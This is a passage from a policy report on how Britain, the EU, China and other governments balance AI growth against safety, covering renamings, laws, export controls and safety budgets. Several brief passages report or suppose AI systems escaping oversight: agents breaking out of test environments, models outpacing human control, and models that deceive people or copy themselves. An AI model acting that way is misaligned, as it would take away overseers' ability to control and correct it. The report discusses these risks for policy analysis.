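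Kyle said the changes would help to "grow the economy", but it is hard to see how dropping research on bias would do that. A company that buys software to rank job applicants has good reason to want it checked for discrimination. Kyle may also have wanted to please the new American administration. He announced the changes days after a summit in Paris at which Britain and the United States both declined to sign the final declaration. Research on bias was unpopular in Washington, where the White House would soon tell NIST to remove references to diversity from its risk framework. The timing is consistent with this motive but does not prove it.

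At the time of the renaming, Kyle also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its AI in public services and scientific research. The government's Sovereign AI unit, which promotes growth, arranged the deal, while AISI tests Anthropic's models. This creates a possible conflict of interest, because a ministry that hopes to use a company's product has some reason to prefer good test results. The institute's founders had wanted government tests to be "independent of commercial pressures".

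AISI has continued to publish research, however. In December 2025 it released its first report on trends, based on tests of more than 30 models, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks half the time, up from just over 10 percent in early 2024. In May 2026 the institute published a study of whether AI systems would become harder to oversee. It had two dozen researchers in February 2024, according to the AI Safety Institute (2024), and more than 100 technical staff by the fall of 2026.

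### Security as a condition of growth

Ministers continued to describe AI as an economic contest. In the UK government's *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic big choices*, Rachel Reeves, then in charge of the Treasury, promised the fastest adoption of AI in the G7 group of rich democracies. Despite the title, this frames AI as a matter of competitiveness rather than a race, because adoption has no finish line. Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, called a pause in AI development "a double betrayal" of British talent and interests, according to Caithness Business' *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*.

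Reeves's successor, John Healey, tied safety spending directly to growth. On October 24, 2026, he announced a package that Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, put at more than £700 million. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the argument has three steps:

1. Britain will gain economically from AI only if its infrastructure, public services and businesses can withstand cyberattacks, biological threats and new dangers from AI.
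2. Better protection will give investors the confidence to build in Britain and encourage businesses and public services to use AI.
3. Wider use will produce growth.

Healey also argued for sovereign AI, with support for British AI companies and chip design so that the country would depend less on foreign technology. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Britain must not rely entirely on systems built overseas.

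The security part of the package includes a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, a center to look for weaknesses in the computer systems of critical infrastructure, and more money for AISI. Nearly all of this counts as security under this report's definitions, because it protects people from attackers and disease. Only AISI also studies what an AI system might do when nobody is misusing it.

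The Treasury's argument works well for cyberattacks. A hospital that fears losing its records may hesitate to connect them to an AI system, and better defenses may persuade it to go ahead. The argument works less well for loss of control. Most of the companies that might build an uncontrollable system are American or Chinese, and the danger to Britain would be much the same whether or not British hospitals used AI. Trust also doesn't measure safety. People may trust a dangerous system because it has not failed yet, or avoid a safe one after reading about an accident with another product.

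Healey's package also depends on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models AISI tests. The two companies promised up to £200 million in credits for the biological laboratory to use on their models. The credits will give the laboratory's scientists better tools, but they also give the government another reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

Soon after a trip to India, Narayan told MPs that people "too often" thought of adoption, trust and safety as involving trade-offs (UK Parliament transcript). The Department of Trade and Industry had made a similar case about safety-critical software in the 1990s. Growth and safety do support each other when safety makes a product more attractive, but a rule that delays a profitable model for several months still has an economic cost, even if the delay is worth it.

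### The prime minister's warning

Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister by September 2026, gave human control of AI more weight than Healey had. On November 29 AISI's leaders sent him a letter, and the next day he read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the prime minister. AISI's leaders wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives the transcript. AISI's leaders also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that these methods would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control,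 calls for global action* (2026).

In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by his office, Prime Minister Burnham called for international agreement on four principles: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The first principle concerns safety in the strict sense, although the British government had already renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

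Much of the warning's urgency still came from security concerns. A cyberattack had just disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays welfare benefits, and Burnham thought the attackers had used AI. He told the MPs that victims had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

Britain will lead the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Burnham wants the group's members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit that November. He has offered other governments AISI's help testing models. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

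### International principles before a British law

Starmer's government had planned its own AI law. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites reports that the bill would make companies' voluntary safety promises binding and turn the AI Safety Institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. That independence would have better protected it from changes of political direction like the one in February 2025.

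The government has not introduced the bill and has set no date for one, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On September 28, 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that existing regulators would continue to deal with most AI systems where people use them, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The medicines regulator would handle a medical chatbot, for example. Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) reported that ministers were struggling to agree on how far new rules should go. When the Liaison Committee asked Burnham about a bill, he indicated that common international principles should come first.

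Britain has good reasons to seek an agreement with other countries first. Most of the leading developers are outside its jurisdiction, and a strict British law might lead them to release their models later in Britain than elsewhere without making the models any safer. The weakness of Burnham's plan is that an agreement needs the United States. In September Burnham told the United Nations that Britain could be an "honest broker", hours after Trump had told the same meeting that he would resist efforts to rein in AI (Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*). Burnham has acknowledged that governments may have to start introducing safeguards before the summit.

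In the meantime, AISI can test models before release only with developers' consent. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found ten gaps in British rules. AISI has no legal power to demand a model before its release, developers do not have to report incidents, and ministers cannot stop a dangerous release. A company could release a model even if AISI's testers judged it unsafe. The MPs called for a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, along with other new laws and an international convention. They wrote their report after AI agents broke out of test environments that year.

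Like the Treasury, the committee started from the premise that people will not use AI widely unless they trust it, and it even put "growth" in its title. It concluded that Britain needed binding rules, while ministers favored spending and cooperation. People who agree that safety is good for growth can therefore still disagree about how strict a government should be.

### The AI Act and the Draghi report

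The European Union wrote its AI law before it began to worry about the economic cost. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in 2021, and it came into force on August 1, 2024. The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and sets strict rules for "high-risk" systems. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, has to look for ways it could harm people, check the training data for bias, keep records and make sure that a person can overrule the results. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, the strictest of which apply to models that could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is in this group, a tenth of the threshold Biden chose for reporting in 2023.

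The EU's AI Act always had an economic purpose too. Lawmakers wanted companies to face one set of rules instead of 27 national ones, and many hoped that a reputation for trustworthy AI would help European firms sell their products.

That confidence faded in September 2024, when Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, published *The Future of European Competitiveness*. The Commission had asked him to explain why Europe was falling behind. Draghi attributed most of Europe's productivity gap with the United States to technology. Only four of the world's 50 largest technology companies were European, and American developers had built about 70 percent of the important AI models since 2017. He thought Europe needed to invest an extra €750 to €800 billion a year. He also counted about 100 EU laws on technology, and criticized the AI Act's extra duties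 for large models because some leading models had already passed the threshold.

The Act cannot have caused the gap Draghi described, because it had come into force only a month earlier and most of its requirements did not yet apply. Draghi put much of the blame on Europe's divided markets and its shortage of capital for young companies. But officials could change regulation much faster than they could create a European capital market. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, made competitiveness the main theme of her second term. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed law to help people claim compensation for harm caused by AI.

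### Public computing sites

The Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* followed in April 2025, three months after Britain's growth plan. It aims to make Europe a leader in AI through more computing power, better access to data, training, wider use of AI and simpler rules. The main public investment is in two kinds of site:

- AI factories are centers built around Europe's public supercomputers, where start-ups and researchers can apply for computing time and technical help. The EU had chosen 13 by the time of the plan and added six more that October.
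- AI gigafactories would be much larger, with about 100,000 advanced chips each, enough to train frontier models. The Commission wanted up to five and proposed a €20 billion fund to attract private money for them.

The Commission also wanted to at least triple Europe's data center capacity within five to seven years. By June 2025 it had received 76 initial proposals from companies and governments for the gigafactories, covering 60 sites. Europe would own the buildings and decide who could use them, but most of the advanced chips would have to come from the American company Nvidia. The plan's headline targets were for chips, sites and capacity. For safety the Commission relied mainly on the AI Act, and it offered a help desk to explain the rules to companies.

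### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mercedes-Benz, asked the Commission to suspend important parts of the AI Act for two years. A spokesman replied that there would be "no pause". In September Draghi called for a pause in the high-risk rules until officials better understood their drawbacks. Trump had meanwhile threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought unfair to American companies. In November the Commission proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology laws.

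The amendment came into force on July 27, 2026, six days before many of the high-risk duties were due to begin. The new dates are from The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
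| Ban on "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

Few legitimate companies sell nudification apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude pictures, so lawmakers could add a ban on them to a law meant to help business. By contrast, the high-risk duties would have affected thousands of firms.

The EU did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which had begun in August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, and an official code of practice lists loss of control as one of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. EU law on frontier models therefore remains stricter than Britain's voluntary system, even after the delay.

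### Retreat or repair?

People who see the delay as a repair to the Act cite missing technical standards. The Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, but does not give a number for each use. European standards bodies were supposed to write the details, and companies that followed them could presume they were obeying the law. The standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline, and several governments were late in appointing regulators. Without the delay, small firms would have had to pay lawyers to guess what the rules meant, and regulators in different countries might have judged the same product differently.

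EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, and more than a hundred other organizations saw the proposal as part of a historic rollback of people's rights. In their view, the delay rewarded companies for lobbying and left people unprotected where software could already cause them to lose out on a job or a loan. The Act also mostly exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the duties begin, until their makers change the design significantly. Each month of delay therefore adds systems that may stay outside the rules for years.

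Late standards only partly explain the decision to delay the duties. The standards were already behind schedule in July 2025, when the Commission refused to wait for them. By November they had fallen further behind, and Draghi, European companies and Washington had added to the pressure for a delay. The Commission first proposed to link the start of the duties to the arrival of the standards, which fits the view that the delay was a practical fix. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, so companies will have to comply in December 2027 even if the standards are late again.

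Lawmakers could have given companies more time and still made the exemption narrower. For example, they could have postponed fines until the standards were ready but required every system sold in the meantime to meet them later. A hiring program sold in 2026 would then have eventually had to pass the same checks as one sold in 2028.

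## How do China's state AI plans treat safety?

Like Alvey and the Strategic Computing Initiative, China's first large state program for advanced technology began as a response to foreign programs. Reagan's Star Wars plan had prompted Western European governments to start Eureka, a joint program for civilian technology, in 1985. In March 1986 four senior Chinese scientists wrote to Deng Xiaoping, the country's leader, urging him to invest in strategic technologies. China Daily's *Program's origin began at symposium in Hebei* describes a fear at the time that China would fall further behind the other space powers. Deng approved, and that November the government launched the 863 Program, named after the year and month of the letter. It covered seven fields, from biology to energy.

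One of its projects aimed at intelligent computers. *Man-Computer Cooperative Intelligent Science and Intelligent Technology* (Dai, 2004) calls it and Japan's Fifth Generation the two important events for AI research in that period. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Dawning 1* (2024), a national center for intelligent computing opened in 1990. Its researchers wrote a parallel operating system in 1992 and in 1993 finished Dawning 1, the first Chinese computer in which several equal processors shared one memory. Machine intelligence projects in Tokyo and at DARPA had also produced parallel computers. Dai recalls that the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen told researchers to aim instead at systems in which people and computers work together.

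*National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)*, from China's Ministry of Science and Technology, sets out the program's aims for 2001 to 2005. Officials wanted "leap-frog" development in chosen fields, more competitive industries, better medicines and a cleaner environment, and they counted intellectual property when judging projects. They set no goal for the safety of computer systems.

### The 2017 plan

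In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national plan for AI up to 2030, which DigiChina translated in full as *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017). The State Council described AI as "a new focus of international competition", noted that the developed countries were making AI strategies, and called for China to build a "first-mover advantage". This is competitiveness framing with a hint of race framing, although the goal for 2030 is a world ranking rather than an end point to reach first.

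| Year | World position | Core AI industry (yuan) | Related industries (yuan) | Ethics, law and safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the advanced countries | Over 150 billion | Over 1 trillion | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | Some technologies lead the world | Over 400 billion | Over 5 trillion | First system of laws and norms, and an ability to assess and control AI security |
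| 2030 | The world's primary AI innovation center | Over 1 trillion | Over 10 trillion | More comprehensive laws and norms |

An official can check the industry targets every year. The core industry had to grow by about 22 percent a year to get from 150 billion to 400 billion yuan in five years, since (400 / 150)^(1/5) ≈ 1.22. The goals in the last column have dates but no numbers, so a government that had passed a few regulations could reasonably report that it had met them.

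The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so Chinese officials could not have replaced one with the other as Britain did. Translators have to choose from the context, and much of what the State Council wrote on the subject in 2017 is ambiguous. The risks the council listed first were lost jobs, invasions of privacy, and problems for the law and international relations. It wanted safety rules for self-driving cars and service robots soon, so that companies could start using the technology quickly. Britain's Treasury made a similar argument in 2026.

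Other passages were more demanding. Regulators were to supervise the people who design and use AI, and to develop tests of a system's risk, uncertainty and interpretability. China would also study "robot alienation" with other countries, which probably means robots that no longer serve the purposes people gave them. But the State Council also expected AI to detect changes in the thinking and mood of groups in time for officials to react, and so to play "an irreplaceable role in effectively maintaining social stability".

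### How targets reach cities and companies

The State Council told ministries to divide the 2017 plan into tasks, name the office responsible for each, set schedules and assess progress every year. An office in the science ministry would run this process, and successful local trials would become models for other places. That December the industry ministry turned the plan into a program for 2018 to 2020. DigiChina's *Chinese Government Outlines AI Ambitions Through 2020* translates that program. Provinces and cities wrote their own plans, often with their own targets for industry size, and tried to attract AI companies with subsidies, land and computing power.

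Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, point out that China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set targets. The government's plan mostly gave local officials a reason to support an industry that was already growing.

Those officials had no comparable numerical target for AI safety. By contrast, Beijing has set provinces yearly limits on workplace accident deaths since 2004, and officials who exceed them can lose promotions. AI accidents are harder to count than mining deaths, because a faulty diagnosis or an unfair loan decision may never come to light. But regulators could have set targets for something easier to measure, such as the share of hospital AI systems that independent testers had examined.

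### Registering algorithms and chatbots

China's binding rules on AI come mainly from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, the programs that choose what people see in news feeds and shopping apps, took effect in March 2022. Companies must let users turn off personalized recommendations and may not use data on users' habits to charge them unfairly different prices. Delivery platforms must consider couriers' pay and working hours when their software assigns orders. Any service that can influence public opinion or mobilize people must register its algorithm with the regulator and complete a security assessment.

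In August 2023 the regulator and six other agencies extended this system to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. A technical standard of February 2024 explains what a company must do before it offers a chatbot to the public:

1. It samples each source of training data and rejects any source in which more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or harmful.
2. It writes at least 2,000 test questions that cover 31 listed risks.
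3. It puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable.
4. It shows that the model refuses at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of the questions it should answer.

Local officials then run their own tests before the service is listed on a public register. The last rule stops companies from avoiding risk by offering a model that refuses to discuss Chinese politics at all.

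The 31 risks fall into five groups. The first is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state or divide the country. The others are discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. The standard mentions models that deceive people or copy themselves as long-term dangers, but sets no pass mark for them. A 90 percent pass mark would suit such dangers badly anyway, because a hundred rude answers in a thousand do limited damage, while a single usable recipe for a nerve agent could kill many people.

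Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. IAPP's *China releases AI Plus plan, rolls out AI labeling law* covers both this rule and the government's next big AI policy. Labels help people recognize deepfakes and fraud, and help censors trace where a video came from.

### AI Plus and the five-year plan

The State Council released its AI Plus policy in August 2025. CSET's *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025) gives the text in English. The policy covers science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, government and international cooperation. It aims for more than 70 percent use of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, but does not say whether these are percentages of people, households or firms, so officials can choose the figure that looks best.

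The State Council addressed the safety of AI systems at the end of its plan. It asked for work on opaque models, bias and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), and for monitoring, warnings and emergency plans. It set no numerical targets or deadlines for this work, and it told regulators to be both "inclusive and prudent". In an earlier passage on public safety, it directed officials to use AI in workplace inspections, disaster relief, policing and the control of online information.

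The National Development and Reform Commission, the main planning agency, coordinates AI Plus. It and the energy regulator wrote a plan for energy, according to CSET's *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission*. The plan for factories calls for officials to choose 1,000 model companies whose methods others can copy, according to CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*. The factory plan also has a general aim of improving safety and security, but sets no comparable number for it.

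China's legislature approved the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 in March 2026. The plan describes "fierce international competition" and commits to pursuing development and security together, according to EUCLERA's full translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that the plan promises "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI and other technologies, and finds policymakers more confident than five years earlier, when they mainly feared being left behind.

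Safety has a larger place in China's 15th Five-Year Plan than in the previous one. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from the newsletter of the Beijing group Concordia AI, finds 30 mentions of AI in the plan. The planners want stronger registration of algorithms, security assessments, and management of risks throughout a system's life, from early warning to emergency response. Their only examples of risks are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. Concordia AI works on AI safety and has an interest in presenting it as important in Beijing, but it concedes that most of the plan's text on AI continues existing policy and that a general AI law does not look imminent.

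Some delegates at the annual political meetings went further. Qi Xiangdong, who chairs the cybersecurity company Qi-Anxin, warned that AI with superhuman abilities could escape human control. He and two other delegates from the industry recommended using AI for cyber defense, which their companies would be well placed to supply.

### Who studies safety

China has no single counterpart to Britain's AISI. In February 2025 several institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, presented themselves abroad as the China AI Safety and Development Association. Its members keep their own staff and budgets, and one of its main jobs is to represent China in talks with foreign institutes. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models, including loss of control. A government standards committee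 also lists loss of control as a risk in its AI guidance.

These researchers study many of the same dangers as AISI and, like AISI, cannot stop a company from releasing a model. The Cyberspace Administration can, but it mainly examines the content models produce.

### The draft export controls

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a license. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that public comment ran until November 15 and that exporters must register certain transfers until the final rules are issued.

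In the security part of the draft, the ministries would ban exports of AI that writes and alters malicious software, and would require a license to export AI that finds software flaws. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, Xie and Huang (2026) relay the commerce ministry's explanation that criminals or other groups could use such tools against critical infrastructure. The ministry added that controls would help keep AI under human control.

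Other parts of the export rules have little to do with misuse. The journalist Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, lists the tests for large models. An exporter needs a license for a model's core technology if training took at least 10²⁶ operations (the figure Biden had used for reporting), if the model has at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers it adjusts as it learns), or if it ranks among the world's ten best. Under the last test, a model could leave the list because foreign companies had released better ones, even though it would be as dangerous as before.

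The tests for agents, which also measure ability, set a fairly low bar. One covers planning technology that can split a task into 20 or more steps and complete at least 90 percent of the steps. If each step succeeds independently nine times in ten, the agent finishes all 20 with a probability of

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12.

So the technology could need a license even if it failed at seven whole tasks out of eight.

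The controls exempt technology that is already public. Rong notes that they don't cover DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which ranks in the top ten, because its developer has published the whole model, but they do cover Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0. This is backwards for safety, because anyone can download an open model and remove its safeguards, and no ministry can recall it. The exemption makes sense if the government wants foreigners to build on Chinese models. AsiaOne adds that companies could still sell access to restricted models through websites and apps.

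The ministries seem to have worried more about losing companies. The Chinese developers of an AI agent called Manus moved their headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and that December Meta announced it would buy the firm for at least $2 billion. Beijing began investigating within two weeks and banned the purchase in April 2026. Manus announced in August that the deal was off. Rong thinks the case pushed the government toward formal controls. In *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times, analysts said one reason for the update was to prevent the "outflow of core technologies."

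### Spreading AI or protecting the Party

Many foreign specialists think China's policy aims more to spread AI through the economy than to win a race to general AI. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, sums up the approach as self-reliance, diffusion "and a lot of hype". The official texts mostly support this reading. AI Plus sets targets for adoption but none for how capable the best model should be. The five-year plan mentions general AI only as something whose "pathways" China should explore, and it backs smaller models for particular industries alongside large ones. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) contrasts the plan's subdued tone with the success of Chinese developers, who had built seven of the 28 highest-rated language models.

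Still, the government has not given up on leading in AI. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* treats AI Plus as a continuation of the 2017 plan, which aims for world leadership by 2030. Officials also wrote a "top ten" test into export law, which they would be unlikely to do if they were indifferent to the frontier. Public plans are also weak evidence of what a government or its companies are doing in secret.

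The other common view, that China's safety rules mainly protect political control, has some support, but the rules also address other harms. Services must register if they can sway public opinion, and political content is the first risk listed. The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) reports growing use of AI in domestic governance and security. The same regulator also protects couriers and shoppers, however, and the proposed ban on exporting AI for malicious software would guard against a danger that Western governments also fear.

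The 2023 rules on generative AI are the best test of these two views, because the regulator published a draft that April and changed it after companies and lawyers objected. The draft covered research and development and required models' output to be true and accurate. The final version exempts research and companies' internal use, and providers need only take effective measures to improve accuracy. Regulators gave up some protection against unreliable AI for the sake of growth, but kept the ban on content that threatens the state or the socialist system.

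As a result, a factory can install an AI system for its own use without registering it as a public chatbot, which suits the aims of AI Plus. The exemption also covers a laboratory that trains a very capable model and keeps it in-house. Researchers there would be the first to deal with a model that deceived them or tried to copy itself.

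## How much public AI money goes to safety?

Governments often point to their spending as evidence that they take the risks of AI seriously. The safety share is the part of a program's budget that goes to safety:

safety share = money for safety / all the program's money

Both the safety figure and the total depend on what officials, or their critics, count. For example, money for spotting dangerous viruses protects people, but it may have nothing to do with the behavior of AI systems. The total also changes if it includes the computers that researchers use. Britain published an unusually detailed list in October 2026, so its budget is a good example.

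### Britain's October package

HM Treasury announced the package on October 24, four days before the Budget. It listed the first four lines below under security.

| Line | £ million |
|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | 165 |
| AI Security Institute (AISI) | 120 |
| Center to find weaknesses in critical computer systems | 70 |
| National Cyber Shield, which uses AI agents for defense | 60 |
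| **Security lines** | **415** |
| Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British companies | 60 |
| Buying research and development from AI companies | 60 |
| Local AI partnerships | 30 |
| AI Economics Institute, over three years | 23 |
| Chip design academy | 18 |
| AI challenge prize | 15 |
| **All lines** | **621** |

The total comes from EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026), which notes that the government never published one. The four security figures match the official list, and *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) gives the same figures for most of the other amounts.

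The total is less reliable because it combines funding for different periods. It also leaves out £10 million a year for research on how AI will change jobs, because that funding has no stated end date. Including three years of it would bring the package to £651 million.

The Budget then added £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit and £24 million for cybersecurity in public services such as hospitals and schools, bringing the total to £685 million. Including three years of research on jobs makes it £715 million, which would fit Koopman's figure of more than £700 million.

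On the October 24 list, the safety share could be almost anything:

| What counts as safety | £ million | Share of £621 million |
|---|---|---|
| The whole package | 621 | 100% |
| The four security lines | 415 | 67% |
| AISI only | 120 | 19% |
| Research on loss of control, if it received a third of AISI's money (an invented figure) | 40 | 6% |

Some news outlets used the first definition. The totals in the headlines of Dunya News' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) and Black Country Radio's *UK pledges to spend £600m to defend against AI health and security threats* (2026) include everything, even investments in British companies and the chip design academy.

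Under the second definition, about two thirds of the money goes to safety, but much of that is for using AI to protect people from other threats. The biosecurity initiative includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. The other £65 million is for monitoring diseases and developing medical countermeasures, which would be useful even if language models didn't exist. The two cyber lines are mainly for defending computers against attackers, with or without AI. AISI is the only one of the four recipients whose main job is to test AI systems, and it gets about a fifth of the package.

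The Budget includes a £40 million unit that, according to Koopman, will detect and respond to AI systems "operating outside their intended controls". That is a safety task by the definitions used here, although the unit has "Security" in its name. Adding its funding to AISI's gives £160 million, or 23 percent of £685 million.

Counting the companies' gifts could change the figure again. OpenAI will give the laboratory £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic will give up to £100 million in credits, access to models and technical help. Ingham (2026), in *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget*, reports that the laboratory will be an independent non-profit. On paper, the companies could contribute twice as much as the state, but none of it in cash. Credits are hard to value because a company can price them at what customers pay, while its own cost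 is much lower. If the government counted them at face value, security would make up 75 percent of the October 24 package.

### Britain's other AI budgets

The October money came on top of a larger settlement. In its 2025 Spending Review, the government set aside £2 billion to carry out the AI Opportunities Action Plan. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, AISI would receive £240 million of this, or 12 percent, and the new Sovereign AI Unit up to £500 million. Highways Magazine gives the period as 2026–27 to 2029–30, so AISI would have about £60 million a year if it spent the money evenly. With the October package included, its share is

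(240 + 120) / (2,000 + 621) ≈ 14 percent.

Two other budgets could belong in the total. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* sets out a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, including £750 million for a national supercomputer. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, according to a government text on UKPOL. If both sums were entirely new money, AISI's share would fall to about 7 percent. But some of the £1.6 billion is for work the funder does for the technology department, and the 2025 settlement was already meant to pay for a twentyfold increase in public computing. Some money has therefore probably been counted twice, and AISI's true share lies between 7 and 14 percent.

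That is at least as high as in the early 1990s, when the £12 million for research on safety-critical software equaled about 6 percent of Alvey's public money.

Safety's share of public AI spending can fall without any cut to safety work. Suppose a government spends £2 billion on AI, including £240 million on safety, and then buys a £750 million supercomputer. Safety's share drops from 12 to about 9 percent, but safety researchers may even be better off if they can use the machine.

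### CAISI and the $5 billion for science

The US Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call. AISI's £60 million a year is about $80 million at the exchange rate Reuters used for the British package, or about eight times CAISI's maximum.

The House bill to write CAISI into law would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year, so the center could receive less. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, withdrew an amendment that would have authorized $100 million a year and put CAISI ahead of AISI. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, also supported more than $20 million but wanted to settle the figure later.

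Congress had not finished the 2027 budget by mid-November, six weeks into the fiscal year. The Senate Appropriations Committee's (2026) draft of the bill that covers the Commerce Department, dated November 12, was still awaiting a committee session. When Congress is late, it usually passes stopgap laws that keep agencies' funding near the previous year's level, which for CAISI would be at most about $10 million.

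The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the weather agency "to enhance American competitiveness". The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists $414.2 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. That is about 20 times what the House bill would allow CAISI. The bureau's controls cover far more than AI, but the government used them to force Anthropic to withdraw two models in June.

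CAISI's funding looks tiny beside the $5 billion pledged for AI in science, but the comparison is rough because it depends heavily on the period the pledge covers, which Kovac does not report.

| CAISI's yearly funding | Compared with $5 billion spent in one year | Compared with $5 billion spread over six years |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million (2026 appropriation) | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| $20 million (House bill) | 0.4% | 2.4% |
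| $100 million (withdrawn amendment) | 2% | 12% |

The $5 billion comes from other agencies and does not include CAISI's money, so these percentages are not the share of AI spending that goes to safety. But even the largest proposal for CAISI in the table would be small next to the government's spending on using AI.

### Canada and India

Canada and India each announced a large AI program in the spring of 2024 with a separate budget line for safety, which makes safety's share of the money easier to calculate.

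In April 2024 Justin Trudeau's government announced C$2.4 billion to secure what it called Canada's AI advantage. About C$2 billion was for computing power for researchers and companies. The rest included C$200 million for start-ups, C$100 million to help smaller businesses use AI and C$50 million to retrain workers. Another C$50 million, about 2 percent of the package, was for a new AI safety institute, which opened that November.

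Another C$5.1 million was for a commissioner to enforce a proposed AI law, but the bill died in January 2025 when Trudeau suspended Parliament. Counting this money barely changes the share of Canada's public AI funding that goes to safety, though a working regulator might have done as much for safety as the institute.

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years. The largest part, 45.6 billion rupees, was for computing power. "Safe and Trusted AI" received 205 million rupees (about $2.5 million), which is 0.2 percent of the total and a tenth of Canada's share. The money funds university projects on topics such as reducing bias and auditing algorithms. In January 2025 India announced an AI safety institute that would work through existing universities and research bodies.

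| Program | Period | Total | Safety line | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI action plan | 2026–2030 | £2 billion | £240 million | 12% |
| Canada's 2024 package | Mostly five years | C$2.4 billion | C$50 million | 2% |
| IndiaAI Mission | Five years from 2024 | 103.7 billion rupees | 205 million rupees | 0.2% |

The gap between Britain and Canada is too large to come from differences in counting, since both figures are for a national institute and both totals include public computing. India is harder to judge, because if professors on ordinary university salaries do most of the safety work, much of its cost will not appear in the mission's budget. Still, the mission gave computing more than 200 times as much money as safety. An institute that tests advanced models needs its own engineers and computing time, and half a million dollars a year does not pay for much of either.

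### Measuring research instead of budgets

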